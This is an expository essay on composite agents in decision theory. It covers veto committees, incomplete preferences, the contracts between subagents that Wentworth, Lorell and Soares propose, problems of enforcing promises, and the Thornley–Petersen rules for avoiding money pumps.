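# Commitment, enforcement and incomplete contracts inside composite agents

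## Subagents, vetoes and the gains they pass up

A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from the interaction of parts that have goals of their own. A committee is a simple example, since its members want different things and its decisions depend on the rules they vote or bargain under. A market is another, if all its traders are treated as a single buyer facing the outside world. Some theorists describe a single mind the same way. In *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024), for instance, a person has an optimistic and a pessimistic self, and ranks one course of action above another only when both selves agree.

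The subagents that make up a composite agent can often gain by trading favours, with one giving way now and another giving way later. But the one that gives way first benefits only if the other returns the favour. Economists study this problem in contracts between firms, political theorists in constitutions, and decision theorists within a single agent. All of them start from some account of what it means for an agent to prefer one thing to another.

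### Complete and incomplete preferences

Decision theorists usually require an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out both conditions as axioms. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number so that the agent always favours the option with the higher number.

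For risky choices, the numbers have to carry more information. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can assign Cardiff 1 and Amsterdam 0. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4, the lottery's average value. With numbers fixed this way, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

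Preferences are incomplete when some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many people have no ranking of these options, and it would be a mistake to record them as indifferent. The economist Michael Mandler gives a test in *Economics without Preferences* (2025), where he points out that if someone cannot compare two options, improving one of them need not make it the better one. If the first option taught three people to read instead of two, someone who thought the original options exactly equal would now have to favour it, while someone who could not compare them might still be unable to.

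Whether rationality requires completeness is an old dispute. In a 1962 paper, Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. For economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses, completeness follows from the definition, because people always choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and on that view completeness isn't guaranteed, because a person may have no such judgment.

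### A committee in which everyone holds a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), the starting point for much later discussion of composite agents, shows that incomplete preferences can be described naturally in terms of subagents. Its example is an agent that chooses pizzas. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If the choice is between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has.

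No utility function over the four pizzas produces this behaviour. If mushroom has the higher utility, the agent should trade pepperoni for mushroom, but it refuses. If the two have equal utility, the agent should swap either for the other plus a penny, but it refuses that too. A veto committee of two can produce the behaviour. One member wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni, and the committee trades its current pizza only if neither objects.

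Wentworth's general claim is that a veto committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. Acyclic means that no chain of preferred swaps leads back to where it began. Leaving ties aside, the proof starts with an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. If the agent does not rank two options, say pepperoni and mushroom, adding an arrow from pepperoni to mushroom cannot create a loop, because a loop would need an existing path from mushroom to pepperoni, and then the agent would have ranked them. Without loops, all the options can be lined up so that every arrow points forward, and each option's place in the line serves as its utility for one committee member. Adding the opposite arrow instead and lining the options up again gives a second member, who disagrees with the first about this pair. Repeating this for each unranked pair completes the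 committee. Every member respects all the original arrows, and on every unranked pair some member objects to a swap in either direction, so the committee accepts a swap exactly when the original agent would.

This recipe usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is one for an agent with complete preferences and two for the pizza agent. These are literal dimensions, since one can plot the four pizzas on a sheet of paper, with one member's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, so that the agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when it is no lower on either axis and higher on at least one. If anchovy becomes a third optional topping, and the agent still prefers more toppings and otherwise keeps what it has, two members are no longer enough. Some member must object to trading pepperoni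 alone for mushroom and anchovy, some member to trading mushroom alone for pepperoni and anchovy, and some member to trading anchovy alone for pepperoni and mushroom. No member can object to two of these trades. For example, a member who ranks pepperoni alone above mushroom and anchovy also ranks it above mushroom alone, and so cannot rank mushroom alone above pepperoni and anchovy. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

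Economists had already worked out much of this. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, proves that preferences over finitely many options are exactly the rankings shared by every utility function in some family, and traces the idea to Szpilrajn's theorem that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem, but much of the answer for lotteries already existed. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had shown that an agent who satisfies the other standard axioms behaves as though a set of expected-utility maximisers had to agree.

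An agent's choices alone do not determine which subagents it contains or how strong their preferences are. The pizza agent's behaviour fits two members who each care about a single topping, but it fits equally well two members who like both toppings and differ only over which is better. Not every composite agent works by veto, either. Suppose three members rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and decide by majority. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle, which a unanimity rule would prevent.

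Wentworth nevertheless conjectures that human behaviour approximates that of a committee of utility maximisers, because people's choices depend so heavily on where they start. Experiments have found such dependence. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, cite a 1989 study by Jack Knetsch in which about half the participants picked the first of two goods when they chose freely. When participants were given the first good and allowed to swap it, around 90 percent kept it. So roughly four in ten would have picked the second good in a free choice but would not trade for it. A veto committee would behave this way, but so would a single agent who dislikes giving up possessions. Later critics have also questioned how well such experiments isolate the effect.

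If the pizza committee holds plain cheese and is offered pepperoni or mushroom, and neither member objects to either, the veto rule alone does not determine which it takes. Masatlioglu and Ok's own model also covers this choice. In one version, a person leaves the status quo only for options that do at least as well on every one of a set of criteria, and then picks among those options with a single utility function.

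### Why a market's choices depend on who holds the wealth

Wentworth's main non-food example of a veto committee is a financial market. Each trader controls only their own holdings and refuses any trade that makes them worse off. Such a market does not in general behave like a single, very competent investor (what economists call a representative agent), despite its reputation for leaving no easy profit.

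Suppose one trader spends everything on bread and another spends everything on wine. Both goods cost 1 a unit, and the traders have 100 between them. If the bread lover holds 80 of it, together they buy 80 units of bread and 20 of wine. If the wine lover holds 80, they buy 20 of bread and 80 of wine. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so the pair could afford either basket each time, and they have chosen each over the other. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, stresses that a group of ordinary maximisers can reverse its choices like this, though a textbook consumer never would.

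The missing variable is the distribution of wealth within the market, which past trades have changed. Wentworth calls it hidden state, and compares it to a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The apparent inconsistency disappears if "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" count as different situations. The traveller cannot move directly from one to the other, and so has no preference between them. Similarly, a market cannot choose between two distributions of its own wealth, because someone would have to agree to become poorer.

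There are exceptions. According to Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, total demand is independent of the distribution of wealth only when, at any given prices, every consumer would spend an extra pound in the same way. This is true of people with identical tastes who divide large and small budgets in the same proportions, but rarely of real populations. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, likewise find that a representative agent requires strong restrictions on individual utility functions. Kirman warns that even where one imaginary consumer reproduces all of a group's choices, that consumer may prefer situation *a* to situation *b* while every actual member prefers *b*. A utility function that fits a composite agent's choices therefore does not guarantee that its parts are doing well.

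### Sure losses and missed gains

The usual objection to badly ordered preferences is that an agent who has them can lose money. Suppose an agent will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a dollar for A. After these three trades, each of which it wanted, the agent has A again and one dollar less, which makes it the victim of a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes such a victim as someone who ends up paying for what they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices were coming.

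A veto committee can't end up with its original pizza minus a dollar through a series of trades it accepts. Each accepted trade leaves every member at least as well off as before, so the whole series does too, whereas losing the dollar would leave any member who cares about money worse off. Mandler defends the same policy for individuals in the chapter *The Rationality of Choice*, arguing that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by keeping what they have until someone offers them something unambiguously better.

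Never passing up a sure gain, though, is a stricter standard than never taking a sure loss. In a household of two, for example, one person might care only about the number of pepperoni slices and the other only about the number of mushroom slices. They have one slice of each. A pizzeria will swap those for three mushroom slices, and will swap three mushroom slices for two of each, but it won't swap one of each directly for two of each.

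| Household holds | Pepperoni slices | Mushroom slices |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1 | 1 |
| Three mushroom | 0 | 3 |
| Two of each | 2 | 2 |

If both members judge each swap by itself, the pepperoni lover vetoes the move to three mushroom slices, and the household stays at one slice of each kind. The mushroom lover would have vetoed the next swap anyway. Nobody has lost a slice and there is no money pump, but the two available swaps together would have doubled what each member had.

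Economists call an outcome efficient when no available change makes one party better off without making another worse off. Here two of each is efficient, but one of each is not. Three mushroom slices is also efficient, because any move away from it makes the mushroom lover worse off, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. The standard is useful because it doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's, which utility functions alone don't allow. Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on which changes count as available. No single swap offered to a household with one of each makes both members better off, but the two swaps together do.

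In 2019 Wentworth argued that a veto committee passes up no gains. This is correct by the first standard. He later gave up the stronger reading, and he and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that subagents would sign contracts to recover gains of this kind.

In the household, the obvious contract is that the pepperoni lover allows the first swap and the mushroom lover promises not to veto the second. But once three mushroom slices are on the table, the mushroom lover does better by breaking the promise and keeping all three than by honouring it and having two. The pepperoni lover can foresee this and would be left with nothing, so the safe course is to veto the first swap. Both want the deal and know it would leave them better off, but they lack enforcement, meaning anything that would make keeping the deal possible, compulsory or worthwhile for the one who would rather break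 it. For composite agents in general, the question is what makes the part that must lose today keep its promise and, if something does, whether the whole is still a committee or has become an agent with one utility function.

All of this assumes that the subagents know each other's goals. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that they share the same beliefs about which offers will turn up. Without such knowledge, bargains can fail even if every subagent would keep its promises. If the pepperoni lover cannot tell how much the other minds giving up a mushroom slice, the mushroom lover has a motive to exaggerate and ask for something extra. The two may then never reach an agreement, and even a perfect enforcer could not help them.

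## The argument that subagents will contract their way to one ranking

An argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed Wentworth's mind about veto committees. Soares holds that subagents clever enough to notice a missed gain will find some way to collect it. *Why Not Subagents?* turns this into a general argument. A contract among the members of a veto committee, sometimes one that includes a lottery, can recover the gains that their vetoes forgo. The members run out of contracts worth signing only when the committee's preferences amount to a utility function. If this is right, these contracts will eventually turn a veto committee into an agent with a single ranking.

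### Trades that one member would always block

Soares's simplest example has two traders, Alice and Bob, who both value peppers and mushrooms. Someone offers their market two trades. In the first, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, so neither happens. If they accepted both, Bob would be back where he started and Alice would have two extra peppers. She could give one to Bob, and each would have one more pepper than before.

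Wentworth objected that this depends on Alice and Bob being able to trade on the side, at a price that differs from the market's. Soares replied that they would fight to set up such a side channel, and added a case in which they have no side channel. Alice and Bob both know that they will get one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. Whichever offer arrives, the person who would lose $1 has a reason to veto it. But if they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50.

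Both traders are better off after trading the peppers, but the dollar agreement is certain to leave one of them a dollar poorer, and it was good for that person only as a bet. Economists use *ex ante* for the position before anyone knows who must give something up, and *ex post* for the position afterwards. Alice and Bob both want the agreement ex ante, but one of them would do better without it ex post. Bob may well keep his word here, because he would lose only a dollar. But by the time he has to pay, his chance of the million has gone, so paying can't gain him the half-million he once expected.

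Soares grants that the rational agents of economics textbooks might fail to keep such an agreement, but he thinks they reason badly and that smarter agents would do better. He also grants that utility functions alone don't settle what Alice and Bob will agree to, because their utilities have no common unit. They also need a shared idea of a fair split. One candidate is to give each person a utility halfway between those of their best and worst possible deals, which doesn't depend on how each utility is scaled.

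Wentworth partly conceded, but pointed out that no such argument will make a pancreas and a thalamus start trading energy. Many real systems avoid sure losses but still miss sure gains. Soares accepted that as a description of the world, so his claim covers only subagents capable enough to see the gain and arrange a deal.

### The pizza deal

*Why Not Subagents?* makes the argument with two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. They get three offers to swap their current pizza for a random one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each sometimes accepted the swap he vetoes, they could eat pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as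 often as before.

A smaller version with three toppings shows exactly what a contract is worth to each of them.

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Each round, the friends start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and get one offer before they eat. The pizzeria offers anchovy if they hold mushroom and pepperoni if they hold anchovy.

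If both use their vetoes, they eat whatever they started with. David then averages 2, halfway between 1 and 3, and John averages 1.5. If neither uses his veto, mushroom becomes anchovy and anchovy becomes pepperoni, so David averages 2.5 and John 2. Each gains half a unit because they still eat anchovy half the time but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half.

So before the round begins, John promises not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now behave like one agent who likes pepperoni best, then anchovy, then mushroom. Adding their utilities produces this ranking, but neither friend holds it, since David puts anchovy first and John puts anchovy last.

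This deal never benefits both of them in the same round. If they start with mushroom, John loses 1 and David gains 2, and the payoffs are reversed if they start with anchovy. If they knew the starting pizza, one of them would refuse to sign. Foresight doesn't help either, because the round has only one offer, so no later swap can make up for the loss.

If John and David could pay each other, they wouldn't need a promise. Suppose a pound were worth one unit of utility to each of them. Whoever gained 2 from a swap could immediately pay £1.50 to the other, who lost 1, and both would come out half a unit ahead. Without money, all David can give John in return for anchovy tonight is pepperoni on some other night, so they need a promise.

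### What the lottery is for

The deal works neatly because the two starting pizzas are equally likely. If the friends instead started with mushroom only a quarter of the time, David would have to give way three times as often as John. If neither of them ever vetoed, David would average 2.25, down from 2.5, so he would not sign.

The solution in *Why Not Subagents?* is to make one promise depend on chance. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third.

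| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both veto | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Neither vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| With the lottery | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

John's concession turns every mushroom start into anchovy, which adds a quarter of all rounds to anchovy's share. Three quarters of rounds start with anchovy, and David's concession turns a third of those into pepperoni, which removes the same amount. Anchovy is therefore as common as it was under the vetoes, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom. In general, if *m* is the chance of starting with mushroom, and John and David give up their vetoes with probabilities *p* and *q*, anchovy keeps its share when *pm* = *q*(1 − *m*).

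We hold anchovy fixed because it is the topping John and David disagree about. More anchovy would please David and displease John, and less would do the opposite, so we would need to know how strongly each of them felt to judge whether such a change was worthwhile for both. A pure move from mushroom to pepperoni benefits both as long as both prefer pepperoni, whatever numbers we put in the table.

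Suitable probabilities exist under very general conditions. If anchovy's share falls when both friends give up their vetoes completely, as in the example, David is conceding too much. Lowering his probability towards zero raises anchovy's share smoothly from below its original level to above it, so some probability in between must restore the original share. If anchovy's share rises instead, the same reasoning applies to John's probability.

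The lottery creates its own difficulty, because whatever the result, one of the friends will want to cancel the contract before the pizzeria has offered them anything. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the draw takes place as soon as the contract is signed and settles each friend's veto from then on. Two times in three, David keeps his veto and John loses his. They then eat anchovy in every round, and John averages 1, down from 1.25 without a contract. The rest of the time, David loses his veto and averages 2.25, down from 2.5.

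### Where the contracting stops

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete when it prefers one option to another but ranks neither against some third option. John and David, as a pair, have such preferences over pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. When preferences are strongly incomplete and the relevant offers have some chance of arriving, a contract like the one above can shift some probability from the worse option to the better one.

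If no such trio exists, the preferences already amount to a utility function. Suppose an agent ranks neither X against Y nor Y against Z. Then it cannot rank X against Z, because the three would form such a trio, with X and Z ranked and Y unranked against both. The options therefore fall into groups, and the agent ranks two options exactly when they are in different groups.

Suppose the agent prefers option A in one group to option B in another, and let C be another member of A's group. The agent must rank C against B. It cannot rank C below B, because transitivity would then place C below A, a member of its own group. The same reasoning covers the rest of both groups, so the agent prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. We can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

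Oddly, by the new standard the agent in *Why Subagents?* already has a utility function, although it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It ranks plain cheese below both of these and the pizza with both toppings above them, so its four pizzas contain no strongly incomplete trio, and the two single-topping pizzas get equal utility. The original objection to treating them as equal was that the agent should then swap one for the other plus a penny, which it refuses to do. But pepperoni plus a penny is a new option. The agent prefers it to pepperoni and ranks neither against mushroom, so the three form a strongly incomplete trio. The agent therefore has something to contract over only once small sums of money are on offer.

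One critic, xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, objects to treating options in the same group as equally good. Xuan imagines that either John or David will die. John won't trade his life for David's, and David won't trade his for John's, so the pair has no preference between the two outcomes. If these are the only options, a utility function can give both the same number. It would still be strange to describe John and David as indifferent, and xuan suggests calling such a group an "incommensurability set". That term better describes what the two men care about, but the objection doesn't affect this step of the proof, which concerns only whether they have anything left to gain from a contract.

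The numbers also carry less information than expected utilities, because they order the groups but do not determine how the agent chooses between lotteries. For the numbers to do that, the agent's preferences must satisfy further axioms, including independence. If an agent finds A and B equally good, independence requires it to find a coin toss between them just as good as either. Jesse Richardson has a hunch that the contracts which make preferences complete may cause them to violate independence. For example, two members with equal claims to one indivisible prize might agree that the committee should prefer tossing a coin for it to simply giving it to either of them.

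*Why Not Subagents?* then argues that while a strongly incomplete trio remains, the members can sign a contract that is better for all of them. So if they reach a contract that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off, no such trio is left, and the committee has become a utility maximiser. This assumes that every conceivable contract is available to them and that a best one exists, rather than an endless series of slightly better ones. The argument doesn't determine which ranking the committee ends up with.

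The post's alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", is addressed to economists, most of whom hold that real markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell ask them why, if that means traders are missing gains, they haven't got rich by designing the contracts the traders lack and taking a share of the proceeds. Economists can rightly answer that a middleman can profit only from gains the traders have missed. The bread lover and the wine lover of the earlier example buy different baskets depending on which of them is richer, so their market lacks consistent preferences over the total amounts of bread and wine. That is not evidence that they are missing any gain, since neither would sign a contract to become poorer. Soares suggests that such a market can still have complete preferences over who holds what.

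### Beliefs, foresight and one-off choices

John and David can agree on probabilities only if they have similar expectations about the offers. Suppose John thinks they will start with mushroom in four rounds out of five, while David thinks it will be one in five. Each expects to be the one who usually gives way. With the utilities above, each will sign only if the other is more than twice as likely as he is to give up the veto, so no contract can satisfy both.

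Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the deal. A bet would work in this example. John expects mushroom and would bet on it, while David would bet on anchovy. John would then win money in exactly the rounds in which he has to accept anchovy, and David would win in the rounds in which he has to give it up. But they need money to bet with, and if they had money, they could have paid each other for every swap in the first place.

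Another problem is that the traders in *Why Not Subagents?* consider the whole series of offers to come when they draw up the contract, but not when they trade. During the evening, each compares the pizza on the table with the one on offer and ignores what they might later swap it for. The post acknowledges the inconsistency and mentions situations in which it would make sense. A designer, or evolution, might shape the traders' preferences in advance with the results in mind. That is plausible, but then the designer is the one with a reason to complete the preferences, and the traders don't bargain at all.

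If the traders are instead far-sighted throughout, they will value a pizza partly for what they can trade it for. If the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who want to exchange sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should both want to hold mushroom, even though neither likes it much. A contract that replaced mushroom with pepperoni would then leave them worse off. A mushroom pizza also loses value as the evening runs out, or if the friends learn that few vegetarians are around. A fixed ranking of toppings can't reflect these changes, so the contract has to be a policy that covers each offer at each time, given what the friends have learned. Traders who look ahead may also need fewer contracts. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen argue that a far-sighted agent can keep its incomplete preferences and still avoid bad trades.

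According to xuan, the argument also relies on trades that the parties can repeat and reverse. To show this, xuan returns to the question of who lives. Suppose John is in prison and David is dead. Both would prefer that John were free and David still dead. In the pizza example, a contract could move from the worse option to the better one through a third option. Here the third option is that John is dead and David is alive, and no contract can go through it because nobody can bring David back to life and then swap the two men again.

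One reply is that the friends aren't missing anything, because in this case certain offers have no chance of arriving. xuan then gives an example in which the offer does arrive. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a rescue boat may come with room for one. Neither would agree to the other being rescued, so xuan expects bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other.

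That conclusion seems premature. If a fight might injure both men or lose them the boat, each has a better chance of survival if they draw lots, so before the draw both should want to. But the loser is about to die, so no later favour can compensate him and no later punishment can deter him. He has strong reason to fight for the seat, and because both men can foresee this, neither has much reason to rely on the lots. When a choice is irreversible, then, the parties can still stand to gain from a contract but lack the most common reasons for keeping it.

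Bargaining can also break down when nobody's life is at stake, and *Why Not Subagents?* names this as the one way a committee could end up with a worse arrangement than necessary. In the lottery example, with John's veto gone, both friends are better off if David's chance of giving up his own veto is anywhere between one sixth and two thirds. David takes the whole gain at one sixth, and John takes it at two thirds. Holding anchovy fixed gives one third, but David can hold out for less and John for more, so they may fail to agree. This exception is large, because almost any contract worth signing creates a gain that the parties could divide in more than one way. Negotiation also takes time and effort, and for small gains the members may prefer to leave their preferences incomplete.

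### Keeping the promise

Suppose John and David have the same beliefs, the chances are equal, and they have agreed that neither will veto. The table shows the average result for each of them if they keep or break that promise, compared with the result if both vetoed.

| | David keeps | David breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **John keeps** | Both gain 0.5 | David gains 1, John loses 0.5 |
| **John breaks** | John gains 1, David loses 0.5 | Neither gains |

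If only David breaks the promise, mushroom still turns into anchovy but anchovy stays as it is, so they eat anchovy every time. David gets 3, which is 1 more than under mutual veto, and John gets 1, which is 0.5 less. If only John breaks it, they eat mushroom half the time and pepperoni the other half, which gives John 2.5 and David 1.5.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Each person does better by breaking his promise, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept their promises. Keeping the promise loses each of them 0.5 on average and gives the other 1. If David keeps his promise, John gets 1 by breaking his own and 0.5 by keeping it. If David breaks his, John gets 0 by breaking his own and loses 0.5 by keeping it. David faces the same payoffs.

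The average understates the temptation, because John has to give way only when there is a mushroom pizza on the table, and he then loses a full unit by letting the anchovy through. He also knows that David will have nothing to give up in that round, so what David intended to do with an anchovy pizza no longer matters.

Other veto committees face the same dilemma. Suppose one member of a committee wants its office in Leeds and another wants it in York. A coin toss will decide between the two cities, and the losing city will then offer the committee a small grant to move there. If each member would veto a move away from their preferred city, each city has an even chance of ending up with the office. If neither would, the chances are the same, but the committee also gets the grant. Both members should therefore want to give up their vetoes before the toss, but afterwards the one whose preferred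 city won would rather keep the office there.

There are several well-known ways out of a prisoner's dilemma. If the two members expect to face the same choice many times, one who breaks a promise may lose the other's cooperation later. They could also use a commitment device, such as a deposit that John forfeits if he vetoes the anchovy, which would work if he values the deposit at more than one unit. If the members are so alike that their reasoning must lead them to the same decision, neither can expect to be the only one to break the deal, so each chooses between gaining 0.5 and gaining nothing. If they are programs, or something similar, that can read each other's code, each could keep its promise only after checking that the other will too. Such likeness and transparency are more plausible for the parts of one mind, or for the same person at different times, than for two strangers.

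*Why Not Subagents?* includes none of these mechanisms. The new ranking becomes the pair's ranking once John and David sign, and the paper does not cover the possibility that one of them might still use his veto. That may be reasonable if signing a contract rewrites their preferences. But if John is still a separate subagent with his old tastes and veto, the argument that he and David will end up with one ranking assumes that he won't veto the anchovy.

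## Avoiding bad trades with incomplete preferences and no contract

The case for contracts among subagents rests on the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences will sometimes miss a gain. Thornley and Petersen argue instead that an agent able to plan ahead can keep its preferences incomplete and still avoid every dominated course of action, meaning one whose result the agent likes less than the result of some other course open to it. If they are right, such an agent gains nothing by completing its preferences, so it needs neither a contract nor anyone to enforce it.

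### Two money pumps

Thornley's example is someone choosing between a career as an accountant (A) and a career as a musician (B). A+ and A− are accountancy with slightly higher and slightly lower pay. This person prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but doesn't rank any of the three against B. Someone could have these preferences because they care about both money and love of the work but have no exact rate of exchange between them. Suppose the weight on love lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and money gets the rest. The person prefers one career to another only if it scores at least as high at both ends of that range, and higher at one of them.

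| Career | Love | Money | Score if money weighs 0.6 | Score if love weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

This person faces two possible money pumps, both of which begin with an offer to swap A for B. In the souring pump, the second offer is to swap B for A−. The person doesn't rank A against B, or B against A−, so they may accept both offers and end up with A− when they could have kept A. In the sweetening pump, the second offer is to swap B for A+. The person may turn down the first offer and end up with A, when accepting both would have got them A+.

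Neither money pump forces anyone into a bad result. An agent with cyclic preferences wants to make every trade that leads to its loss, whereas this person's preferences permit the bad result but also permit better ones. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Defending incomplete preferences therefore requires only a way of choosing among the permitted options that avoids the bad ones.

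The veto rule from *Why Subagents?* keeps this person away from A−, but also from A+. Thornley's first suggestion, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), was never to settle on something worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who gave up A for B would refuse A−. To avoid the sweetening pump, the person instead needs a policy of never settling on something worse than an option they will be able to reach later.

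### Comparing whole plans

Thornley's Caprice Rule combines the two policies. The agent lists every available sequence of trades and its result. It rules out a sequence if another one's result scores at least as high on all of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It then picks any remaining sequence, possibly at random.

| Plan | Result in the souring pump | Result in the sweetening pump |
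|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | A (struck out, because A+ is better) |
| Swap A for B, then stop | B | B |
| Swap twice | A− (struck out, because A is better) | A+ |

In the sweetening pump, the agent has to make the first swap, but it can still stop at B. Stopping there avoids the dominated result without requiring the agent to form a preference between B and A+.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a related rule and proves what it achieves. He starts from strong maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It removes every option that the agent likes less than some other available option, then any option the agent finds exactly as good as one already removed. If preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing new. Bradley and Petersen include it because they don't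 require transitivity, only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

Under Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at each choice if it is strongly maximal among the plans still open and no plan open earlier was better. In the souring pump, the rule at first removes only the plan that ends in A−. If the agent swaps A for B and is then offered A−, the first condition alone would permit either, since A is gone and the agent doesn't rank B against A−. The second condition removes A−, because the agent could have kept A. In the sweetening pump, at the start, the rule removes the plan of keeping A, and it leaves B and A+ permissible throughout.

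How well the rule works could depend on how the agent plans, so Petersen considers three kinds of planner.

A naive planner picks a permissible plan, takes its first step and then reconsiders. If it knows where each choice leads, the rule prevents it from reaching any dominated result. When results depend partly on chance, Petersen's proof for naive planners also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

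A sophisticated planner works backwards, predicting its own later choices and taking them as given. Gaps in its preferences complicate this. In the sweetening pump, a planner that expects to stop at B sees the opening choice as one between A and B, and might keep A. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested working through each possible later choice separately and then taking the best overall solution. Petersen shows that this isn't always enough when combined with strong maximality alone, because working backwards compares only a few options at a time. A and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, but A is not acceptable once A+ is also available. With Dynamic Strong Maximality, the sophisticated planner avoids dominated results. This holds even if the chance of an event depends on the agent's later plans, as it might if someone has predicted them.

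A resolute planner chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, so it avoids dominated plans by not choosing one. An agent with cyclic preferences can find it hard to stick to its plan, because at some point it has to take an option it likes less than another available one. Thornley points out that an agent with incomplete preferences never has to do this, because its earlier plan only settles choices between options it doesn't rank.

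These results assume that the agent's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, and that it assigns a definite probability to anything it is unsure of.

Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness, objects to the role of memory. Someone who holds B and is considering A− has no reason to refuse it, since A is no longer available and A− is not worse than B. This argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what still lies ahead. Even if rationality requires this, it doesn't follow that capable agents will obey it. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The distinction also matters for contracts between subagents, which are supposed to arise because somebody notices a gain. An agent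 that can avoid A− by remembering A, without ever acting against its preferences, has nothing to gain from such a contract.

### Offers that may never come

Wentworth objects that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. When John and David hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, they can't tell whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley replies that the agent can treat the chance of a later offer as part of the option it is choosing. Suppose A+ becomes available after B half the time, and the agent would take it. Choosing B is then an even gamble between A+ and B. If money weighs more, A scores 6 and the gamble 5.3, so A is better. If love weighs more, A scores 4 and the gamble 5.2, so the gamble is better. The agent therefore prefers neither, and it can keep A without giving up anything it prefers.

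Francis and Gustafsson show that preferring one gamble to another because it sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse leads to a cycle. This undermines one reason for thinking that keeping A is a mistake, which is that the gamble gives A+, which is better than A, if the later offer arrives, and B, which isn't worse than A, if it doesn't. In their example, three equally likely events determine the result of each gamble.

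| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 gives a better result than gamble 2 in event 1, and the agent doesn't rank their results in the other two events, so the principle puts gamble 1 above gamble 2. It likewise puts 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, even though all three gambles give the same chances of the same results.

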